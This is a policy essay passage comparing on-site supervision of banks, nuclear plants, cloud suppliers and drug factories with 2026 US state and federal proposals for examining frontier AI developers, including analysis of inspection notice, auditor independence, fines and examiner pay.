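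Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, and found none. They did find that state regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when the regulators themselves were short of money and trained staff. If that holds more widely, banning examiners from taking jobs at banks would solve only a small part of the problem, and a regulator should worry at least as much about examiners who fear harming the local economy. In a country with one or two leading AI companies, examiners might have the same fear about the national economy. Wills nevertheless argues, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that no form of regulation other than supervision would work for those companies.

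### Living at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three. They may stay at a site for up to seven years, longer than the head of a bank team usually serves. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection and fire safety.

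Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, sit in on meetings and read the daily list of faults that workers have reported. They also come in on some nights and weekends. They can check equipment directly, for example by feeling whether a pump is vibrating, while bank examiners work mostly from documents.

10 CFR 50.70 secures resident nuclear inspectors' access to plants. The plant's owner must give the inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, the owner must give them "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees. The owner must also ensure that its staff and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site, unless the inspector asks them to.

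The ban on warnings lets resident inspectors surprise nuclear plant staff who know they work there. A guard at the gate, for example, may not ring the control room to say that an inspector is on the way. Bank examiners have no equally well-known rule and would benefit less from one, because a loan file changes little in the few minutes after an examiner arrives. AI developers would fall somewhere in between, because a few minutes' warning would not affect access logs but could give someone time to switch monitoring software back on.

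The resident inspectors' work may shrink. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors, partly to remove burdens the order described as unnecessary.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when they found a large hole beside it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant.

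There had been signs. Rust-coloured deposits had built up on the vessel head, and the company's records from a shutdown in 2000 included a photograph of them. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted about a month, clogged within days. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of several of these signs but had not recognised how serious they were. At the time, the NRC regarded boric acid leaks more as a nuisance than a danger, and had given its inspectors little training on them.

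Unfettered access did not help much, because nobody could inspect the top of the vessel while the reactor was running, and the inspectors did not know to insist on an inspection during shutdowns. An AI inspector could similarly have full access to a log without knowing which line matters.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the regulator. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted plants of this type to check their nozzles by the end of the year, and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The company argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for giving too much weight to the cost of an early shutdown. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about past inspections, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The inspectors on site could have checked some of those statements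 against the plant's records, but it was NRC headquarters that granted the delay.

### Financial supervisors at the cloud companies

Financial supervisors have recently gained powers over technology companies because so many banks now run on a few companies' computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical. One of the three becomes the lead overseer for each of these suppliers and works through a joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and from national supervisors of the financial firms that use the supplier.

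Under DORA, the team can demand documents, interview staff and inspect head offices and data centres. It normally gives reasonable notice, but can visit without notice in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. The AI Act contains no such express right to enter the premises of developers of general-purpose models.

DORA also bars EU financial firms from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU that serve EU financial firms if the supplier consents and the foreign authorities do not object. A supplier that refuses information or blocks an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

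The overseer has weaker powers to change what a supplier does. It issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. The overseer can publicise a refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, but few would want to make a large bank leave its cloud provider quickly. An examination team could end up like the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, who had a long list of problems and no quick way to get them fixed.

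The authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. The examination teams have had about a year to work since then, and the authorities do not appear to have published any recommendation or penalty. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the teams may examine them only as suppliers to financial firms. They could check whether a data centre that serves banks is secure, but not whether Google tested its latest model before its own engineers began to use it.

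## US laws and proposals for examining frontier AI developers

No American law appears to let officials routinely examine frontier AI developers the way bank examiners examine banks. Three states require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and federal officials test models before release if the developer agrees. Since the summer of 2026, members of Congress, California lawmakers and an advocacy group have proposed sending outsiders into the companies. The proposals differ on whether the outsiders should be civil servants or private auditors, and whether they should mainly test models or check how the company behaves.

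### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days, and regularly send Cal OES summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

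The hypothetical company that used its coding model for two weeks before testing it would violate SB 53 if it had promised in its framework to test first. But the law gives Cal OES no right to enter the company, question the safety team or read the access logs, and the company's summary of its tests could omit their dates. The state would probably learn of the violation only if an employee reported it. The attorney general could then investigate and seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the two weeks of early use were worth $10 million to the company, one such fine would not deter it, even if officials caught every violation.

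Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect other places too. The federal FRONTIER Act, for example, contains a very similar requirement to send officials quarterly summaries on internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers must fund the office and send it quarterly summaries on internal use. Some law firms expect the office to examine developers as the department examines banks. But the department's power to examine banks comes from banking law, and RAISE does not appear to give the new office a similar right to enter premises or question staff. The office could try to add examinations through its rules, but a developer might challenge any rule that went beyond the Act.

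Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. An auditor who read the access logs could find the two untested weeks, which officials in California and New York would be unlikely to spot in a summary. But the law gives this access to the auditor and does not appear to let state officials examine the company themselves. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

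The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A company could publish a weak plan, follow it exactly and stay within the law.

### Federal access by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal tester of AI models. Developers give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse access or negotiate what the testers see.

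Refusing government testing may be harder than it sounds. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A developer that may later need the government's goodwill has a strong reason to cooperate with its testers. This pressure gives officials access to models, but no regular way to read a company's logs or interview its staff.

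*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had already argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

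The main proposals for going further differ in who would do the looking:

| Proposal | Who looks inside | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Licensed private verifiers | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Government evaluators | The government |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Outside evaluators | The state |
| ARI blueprint | Resident federal examiners, with a separate team to test models | The government |

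### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private companies to check the largest developers.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* sets up two kinds of check. Every large developer must hire a third party to audit each year whether it followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, and reports to the government and the developer at the same time at least every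 six months. The verifier also reviews models used only inside the company, which may fall outside the EU's rules.

Auditors and verifiers can both see records and systems and speak to staff. The annual auditor could therefore compare the test dates with the access logs, ask an engineer what happened in March, and report the late test as a deviation from the framework. Developers may require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take copies. Developers must narrowly tailor any restrictions on verifiers, and a verifier must list in its report anything important that it could not see.

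It is less clear whether a verifier could arrive without notice. The July text provides for "timely access upon request". The *Section-by-Section Summary* published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes access "at any time", which seems closer to allowing surprise visits. Under the July wording, a company could call a two-day response timely, and that would give it enough time to switch its monitoring software back on.

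The July text is also inconsistent about whether officials would see the auditor's full annual report. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy. Another requires the developer, which must publish the report, to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. If the first clause prevailed, the government might not see the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

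The maximum fine for breaking the audit and reporting rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. Two weeks of untested use could therefore cost up to $14 million. For a company that gained $10 million from the early start, cheating would pay whenever

10 > p × 14,

that is, whenever the chance of getting caught was below about 71%. A fine this small can deter only if someone checks nearly every model, so the bill relies much more than the EU's Act does on how thorough the checkers are.

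The standard leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average loss is $1 billion, so a popular model that gave its users $5 billion of benefits would pass on this simple calculation. A more cautious verifier might refuse to judge a catastrophe by its average loss. Both verifiers would also have to estimate the probability of the damage, and nobody has a reliable method for that.

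Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still uses private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have blocked new state duties on audits and incident reports, and its sponsors' summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

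### Why private companies

Supporters of private verification argue that the government should not write methods into law while the science is changing. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards because verifiers can adapt as models and safety practices change. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests because the tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough.

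This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute. It is a weaker argument against government examiners, who can also change their methods and would see several companies' attempts to solve the same problem. The case for private companies depends more on whether they can hire better people and work faster.

The best-known objection is that the developer pays the auditor. The July bill bars a developer and its annual auditor from having financial interests in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Licensed verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. But an auditor may still want its contract renewed, and losing a client would hurt its business in a market with perhaps half a dozen very large ones.

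The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. A cautious verifier would therefore have good reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make a dangerous one hard for officials to find.

ARI argues that a private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do it first and hand some of it over later if good private companies appear. Few organisations have experience with the work, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People who rely on a verifier's reports may therefore distrust it even if it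 takes no money from the industry.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would rely on the government's own testers. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement).

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Such a rule would make the March episode harder to repeat, because the engineers could not lawfully use the model until the evaluators had tested it.

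But someone would still have to check the access logs to see whether they had started anyway, so the value of on-site evaluators depends partly on whether they may look at more than the model. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". To enforce either, officials would need to know how much computing power each project used and how often people actually reviewed the work of AI agents, and they could learn little of this by testing finished models.

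In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that safety should never depend on a company's promise, and Maloy welcomed "an outside set of eyes". Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim called its biggest problem, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

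### Outside auditors in California

On 7 December 2026, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would require large developers to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the developers, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The evaluators would be stationed inside the companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

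When the state assigns the evaluator, the evaluator has much less incentive to please the developer, because the developer cannot reward a mild report with another contract. An experiment with factory auditors in India supports the idea. The arrangement also lets California use private experts without having to hire them all as civil servants.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, strongly endorses the bill and expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. Mowshowitz thinks the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been from the start. However, a federal law might stop the bill. Newsweek notes that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

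A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk, with independent verification. A verifier might check these reports against data centre records, which are harder to distort than a written account of the company's priorities. The bill would also let Cal OES limit the computing power that developers spend on frontier research. Such a limit would give developers a much stronger reason to report false figures, making verification more important.

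### A resident team

ARI's blueprint comes closest to how the largest American banks and nuclear plants work with their supervisors. The group illustrated it in *The Frontier Scenario*, a story about a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. In the story, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners joins Unicorn permanently, and the company cannot refuse them. They can read its internal test results, reports from staff who attack the models, and records of who raised a concern with whom. They do not approve research or take part in product decisions.

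The examiners learn what is normal, so if a test that used to take six weeks takes two, they notice and ask why. An annual auditor might find a complete, fully signed file and see no reason to ask about it.

A different team, made up of specialists from a national laboratory, would test the models. Under ARI's proposal, Unicorn would notify the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. The specialists would then have 30 days to test a version without the usual refusals, in an environment that the government controls, using tests that Unicorn has never seen. They could take longer only if they gave a written reason. If they found nothing, Unicorn could start using the model internally.

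Keeping the teams apart lets a biologist test the same danger at every company and compare the results, without having to know which of Unicorn's managers ignores warnings. The resident examiners need to know that, but may not know how to judge instructions for growing a virus. The separation also makes it harder for friendships with staff to bias the test results in the company's favor.

In the story, the specialists find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests showed. The head of the resident team sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Its own published framework requires it to stop using the model internally while it improves the safeguards, so the government doesn't need an emergency order. Unicorn also reports every quarter how much of its research is done by AI and how much of the result people review. The examiners file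 their own estimates separately, and the regulator treats a large gap between the two as a sign that something is wrong.

ARI wrote the fictional scenario to show its proposal working. In it, Unicorn answers promptly and nobody falsifies a log. A harder test of the design would be a company that disputed every finding, or whose engineers moved their conversations to a channel the examiners couldn't read.

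*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes dedicated examiners inside developers, and compares them to Defense Contract Management Agency staff, who watch weapons being built in contractors' factories. The comparison suggests that a government can work inside a technology company without running it. But the Pentagon is the contractor's customer and can refuse to pay, while an AI examiner would usually have to rely on legal powers.

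### Wills's three conditions

Peter Wills argues that only supervision would work for frontier developers. He holds that governments should supervise an industry only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. An industry that merely contains some dangerous products would not meet these conditions, since a simple ban or a safety standard might be enough.

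The usual alternatives to examinations have clear weaknesses for AI. Writing a fixed rule requires knowing in advance what a safe developer does, and methods of testing frontier models are changing too fast for that. Disclosure lets the company choose which facts to report. Liability makes a developer pay for harm, but only up to what it owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage would bear at most a quarter of the cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

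Private verification is the strongest alternative to government supervision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have standing access to a company and broad discretion over how to assess it, much as a supervisor does. If this worked well, Wills's claim that no other regulation could replace supervision would be wrong, or at least the government would need to supervise only the verifiers. But a private verifier can't order a developer to do anything and depends on officials to act on its findings. Wills's claim is probably right about fixed rules, disclosure and liability. It remains unsettled for licensed verifiers, because nobody has tried supervision or private verification on frontier developers long enough to compare them.

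The second condition depends on how bad the danger is. If advanced AI could kill thousands of people, preventing that is worth a fair amount of error by officials. Someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely would mostly see the downside of giving officials power over companies that produce news, software and political arguments for millions of people.

Recent events show that this drawback is real. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). An administration that disliked a developer could send it more questions than it sent the developer's rivals, or judge its safeguards inadequate the week before a launch. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI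 also came without the kind of fixed procedure that ARI and the FRONTIER Act propose.

The July version of FRONTIER limits the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. A final order must contain a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary has to justify an order at a hearing if the developer asks for one, a federal court can review it, and Congress receives a copy. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

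These protections apply to major decisions. They do little about an examiner who burdens a company with repeated requests, or one who is too lenient. In ARI's scenario, the whole dispute over Unicorn's model also stays confidential. A legislature could give examiners wide discretion over what they look at but little over what they order. A politically motivated examiner could then waste a company's time but could not easily stop its product. However, examiners would be slower to act on problems that no rule had anticipated, and dealing with such problems is one of the main reasons for having supervision.

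The condition that supervision could succeed has the most evidence from other industries and the least from AI. Banks that got more attention from examiners had fewer bad loans, but Silicon Valley Bank collapsed with 31 of its examiners' findings still open. AI is harder to supervise because even the developer may not know whether a model is dangerous, though examiners could still check whether the company kept its promises. Supervision therefore seems likely to succeed at controlling conduct sooner than at measuring risk.

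### Attention and desks

Michael Bennett argues that continuous attention from supervisors matters more than their presence on site. British bank supervisors already work mostly from their own offices, and much of an AI developer's activity leaves digital records that officials could read remotely.

Suppose a government team in Washington has live access to a list of a company's models and who is using them. If engineers started using a model with no test results on 2 March, the team would see it and could telephone the company that afternoon. An examiner working in the company's office without access to those logs might not find out unless somebody mentioned it. Bennett is plainly right in this case, and a law that gave examiners a place in the office but let the company decide what they could access would give officials very little.

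An examiner with a desk at the company can still notice things that nobody writes down, such as the safety team no longer coming to a meeting or an engineer complaining that a test is too easy. Working on site may also be safer, because a live connection to Washington gives thieves another way in. If Bennett's claim holds for AI, how many examiners each company has and how many years they stay matter more than where they sit, and ARI's team of 10 to 12 could spend part of its week elsewhere without losing much.

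### Pay

Examiners need to understand the work of people who earn far more than they do. A US civil servant on the general pay scale earns at most about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. A government that pays ordinary salaries may hire examiners who can check whether a form is complete but can't recognize a badly designed test. It may also lose its best examiners to the companies they examine.

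Funding is the easier problem to fix. A dozen examiners at $1 million each would cost $12 million a year. Developers that need a verifier under FRONTIER spend at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so paying for the examiners would add less than 0.4% to such a developer's annual spending. New York's office already relies on fees from developers, and ARI imagines special hiring and pay rules for the national laboratory that tests models.

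Finding the people is harder, because assigning 12 examiners to each of twelve companies would take 144, plus the specialists who test models. Not all of them need to be leading researchers. An examiner who compares test dates with access logs needs persistence and a good understanding of the company's systems, and former auditors or security engineers might do this well. The government could concentrate its highest salaries on the few who must judge whether the tests are any good.

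### Slower innovation

Developers' most practical objection is delay. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos took 24 hours, but under ARI's timetable the government could hold a new model for 30 days, during which the company's own engineers could not use it to write code or run experiments. A company that finished four such models in a year would be unable to use its newest model for 120 days. It could still use its older models, but the delay might matter a good deal in a race with a foreign rival that faced no such wait.

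However, the delay comes from requiring a test before a model is used, and resident examiners do not need such a test. They can read the logs while the engineers work, though interviews and documents take some staff time. Banks that received extra supervision grew no more slowly than similar banks, but this is weak evidence about AI, where a month's lead matters so much. A legislature worried about delaying developers could begin with examiners and reserve the 30-day wait for models that approach an agreed danger threshold.

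ARI also argues that developers would gain certainty, because they would know what the government will ask for and when. After the restrictions of June 2026, some developers might accept a fixed 30-day wait to reduce the risk of a sudden, indefinite one. They would benefit only if the new procedure replaced the informal pressure. If the White House kept its informal influence over the testers, developers would face the examiners and the 30-day wait, and would still have the uncertainty.

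## What inspections change, with and without notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories in the US and abroad that make medicines for American patients. All of them must follow the same manufacturing rules, but the FDA has almost always inspected American plants without warning and usually told foreign plants in advance. The notice could be as long as 12 weeks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Drug Safety* (2022). Drug manufacturing is therefore one of the few industries where officials can compare inspections with and without notice.

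The FDA had practical reasons for telling foreign plants about inspections in advance. Sweeney explains in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025) that investigators need visas, access to the plant and often translators, and that the trips are expensive. Notice also ensures that the right records and people will be there. In the 2023 fiscal year, the FDA carried out about 22 inspections for every 100 plants, both at home and abroad, according to figures in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Foreign plants were therefore inspected about as often as domestic ones, but had more time to prepare.

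### A Sunday morning in India

In January 2014 the FDA's India office began giving plants one business day's notice or less. Altaf Lal, who ran the office, had learned that some companies told employees to forge records before each visit. Investigators had also let companies arrange their travel, and hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, according to Eban (2019), a journalist who spent a decade investigating generic drugs.

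The first of these visits was scheduled for a Monday, at a plant owned by the Indian company Ranbaxy. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal feared that word had leaked, so the investigators came on Sunday morning instead. They found dozens of workers backdating forms on staff training, laboratory analysis and cleaning. A notebook listed the documents the workers still had to forge. If the investigators had come on Monday, they would probably have found complete records. At another plant, the paperwork for sterility tests was in perfect order, but the samples did not exist.

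Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in "official action indicated", the FDA's most serious category, rose by almost 60% under the initiative. Surprise may not explain all of this increase, because the share also depends on which plants the FDA visits. Across all countries, the share rose from 13% in the 2019 fiscal year to 30% in 2021, although the number of such findings did not rise. The pandemic had stopped most routine visits, so a larger proportion of the remaining inspections responded to a specific concern. In India, the FDA also had new reasons for suspicion in 2014, because Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty the year before to seven felonies over falsified data.

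The FDA ended the initiative in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that it ended abruptly and without explanation, at a time when politicians wanted the agency to approve more cheap generics. GAO gives two official reasons: the FDA lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and it needed to analyse the data it already had. No such analysis appears to have become public. Until June 2020, the FDA's inspection database had no field for whether a plant had received notice. The agency kept some practices from the initiative. It stopped involving plants in its investigators' travel arrangements and began having colleagues brief investigators before an inspection.

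Indian plants have had better results since then. Singh reports industry figures in *Indian pharma sector's regulatory violation instances fell 11% in '24* showing that the share of their inspections in the most serious category fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, while the worldwide share rose from 6% to 14%. The plants may well have improved, but part of the fall could reflect better preparation, because 2014 was the first year of surprise visits and the FDA went back to giving notice for routine inspections soon afterwards.

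### A second pilot, and an expansion that did not wait for it

In March 2022 the FDA began a more careful pilot in India and China. It plans about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 announced ones, and will compare their violations, costs and practical difficulties. Plants get at least eight weeks' notice of an announced inspection and at most 72 hours' notice of an "unannounced" one, though some get less than an hour. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas most inspections used to need only one.

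A pilot of this size can detect a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one. Suppose 13% of announced visits end in the most serious category, the rate for all inspections in 2019. If surprise raised that rate by 60%, to about 21%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference in roughly two out of three such pilots. If surprise raised the rate by only 25%, the test would usually miss the difference.

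The pilot has progressed slowly. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of the planned 500 inspections. The lessons GAO reports from the first phase in India are mostly about logistics. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's inspectors already at the plant, and one plant had gone out of business. In October 2025 Sweeney described the pilot as about 61% complete, with the evaluation still in progress.

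By then the FDA had already announced, on 6 May 2025, that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". According to the announcement, the FDA found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants knew when investigators were coming. One investigator told Eban of Indian plants, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building," but the FDA's findings show that plants don't hide everything when they have notice.

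The share of surprise visits has since risen sharply. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, wrote in 2026 that 87% of the India office's inspections so far that fiscal year had been unannounced, up from 47% the year before. In China the share rose from 19% to 61%. In India, the number of surprise visits changed less than these percentages suggest. Their totals imply about 65 surprise visits there in all of fiscal year 2025 and about 66 in the part of 2026 they covered, while announced visits fell from about 74 to 10. In China, surprise visits nearly doubled, from about 36 to 70. The FDA does not appear to have published what inspectors found on the additional surprise visits.

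Staff shortages limit the FDA's ability to inspect foreign plants at short notice. Investigators based in India and China can do so, while those based in the United States may need months to get visas and arrange travel. But in June 2024, four of the seven posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. Since late 2021, the FDA had hired 105 people into its main pool of investigators and lost the same number.

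The results also depend on which inspector the FDA sends. In June 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that 16 inspectors had found problems in all of their more than 325 inspections in India. Others rarely found any, according to the Deccan Herald. Some of the second group may have visited better plants, but bank examiners also differ in strictness when they rate the same bank. If the FDA gave most surprise visits to its strictest inspectors, it could mistake their strictness for the effect of surprise.

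### Whether inspections improve conduct

The FDA's figures combine the effect of inspections on companies' behavior, any added effect of surprise, and how well officials choose which places to visit. Researchers have studied these separately in other industries. To measure the effect of an inspection, they need to compare inspected companies with similar ones that nobody inspected.

California's workplace safety agency provided such a comparison by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, matched 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that it could have chosen but did not. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, saving about $355,000 per inspection over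 five years. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator at 960 industrial plants. For two years the regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants. Inspectors caught more violations and sent more warnings, but only slightly more plants obeyed the limits, and average pollution hardly changed.

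Penalties probably explain much of the difference. The Gujarat regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, so an ordinary offender could expect another letter. The experiment doubled the chance of getting caught, but for companies that faced almost no fine, cheating could still pay. California's inspectors, by contrast, could fine a company for an ordinary hazard.

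The plants in Gujarat were also already being inspected sometimes, while many of the Californian workplaces might otherwise have gone years without a visit, and a first inspection may well change more than a third one does. The cost of complying differed too, because a saw guard is cheap and stays in place, but a plant has to pay to run its pollution controls every day. An AI regulator whose officials visited every month but never fined anyone would be in roughly the same position as the inspectors in Gujarat.

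### Auditors paid from a common pool

Inspections also achieve little if the inspector's report is false. Gujarat requires many plants to have private audits of their pollution, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. The same four economists tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which switched to the new system.

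Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers and not just measuring badly.

Under the new system, the regulator assigned each auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated some measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount but more than the extra inspections achieved.

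The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only some of them. California's proposed ASSURE Act would have the state assign evaluators to AI developers, but that may not be enough unless someone also repeats the evaluators' work. An official could rerun an evaluator's test on the same model and compare the scores, but checking an evaluator's impression of a company's safety team would be much harder.

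### What surprise adds

Polluters may emit less on monitored days if they know the schedule. Many air pollution monitors in the United States take a sample only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that the air over monitored areas was about 1.6% dirtier on the other five days. The gap grew when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal limit, and cities issued more pollution warnings on days when the monitors were running.

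The average gap is small, probably because most drivers and many factories ignore the monitoring schedule. But the monitors made the air look cleaner than it was, most of all where the law was about to apply. The satellites could detect this because nobody was adjusting their behaviour to influence the satellite readings.

Hospitals can't prepare for a particular date in this way, because inspectors from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, arrive without notice and usually stay for a few days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. In the inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. Adjusted for differences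 between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000. The improvement was larger at major teaching hospitals.

The patients were similar in both periods, and standard measures of patient safety, such as infections and falls, did not change significantly. The researchers could not see what the staff did differently, but it stopped when the inspectors left. The staff may have concentrated harder because someone was watching.

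The hospital study is compatible with the Californian one, where injuries stayed lower for years, because an inspection can lead to lasting repairs without making anyone pay attention for long. A factory can repair a dangerous machine once, but a nurse has to check every patient every day. Surprise also wears off quickly. Hospital staff know about the inspectors within minutes of their arrival, so what inspectors see on the third day may already be better than usual.

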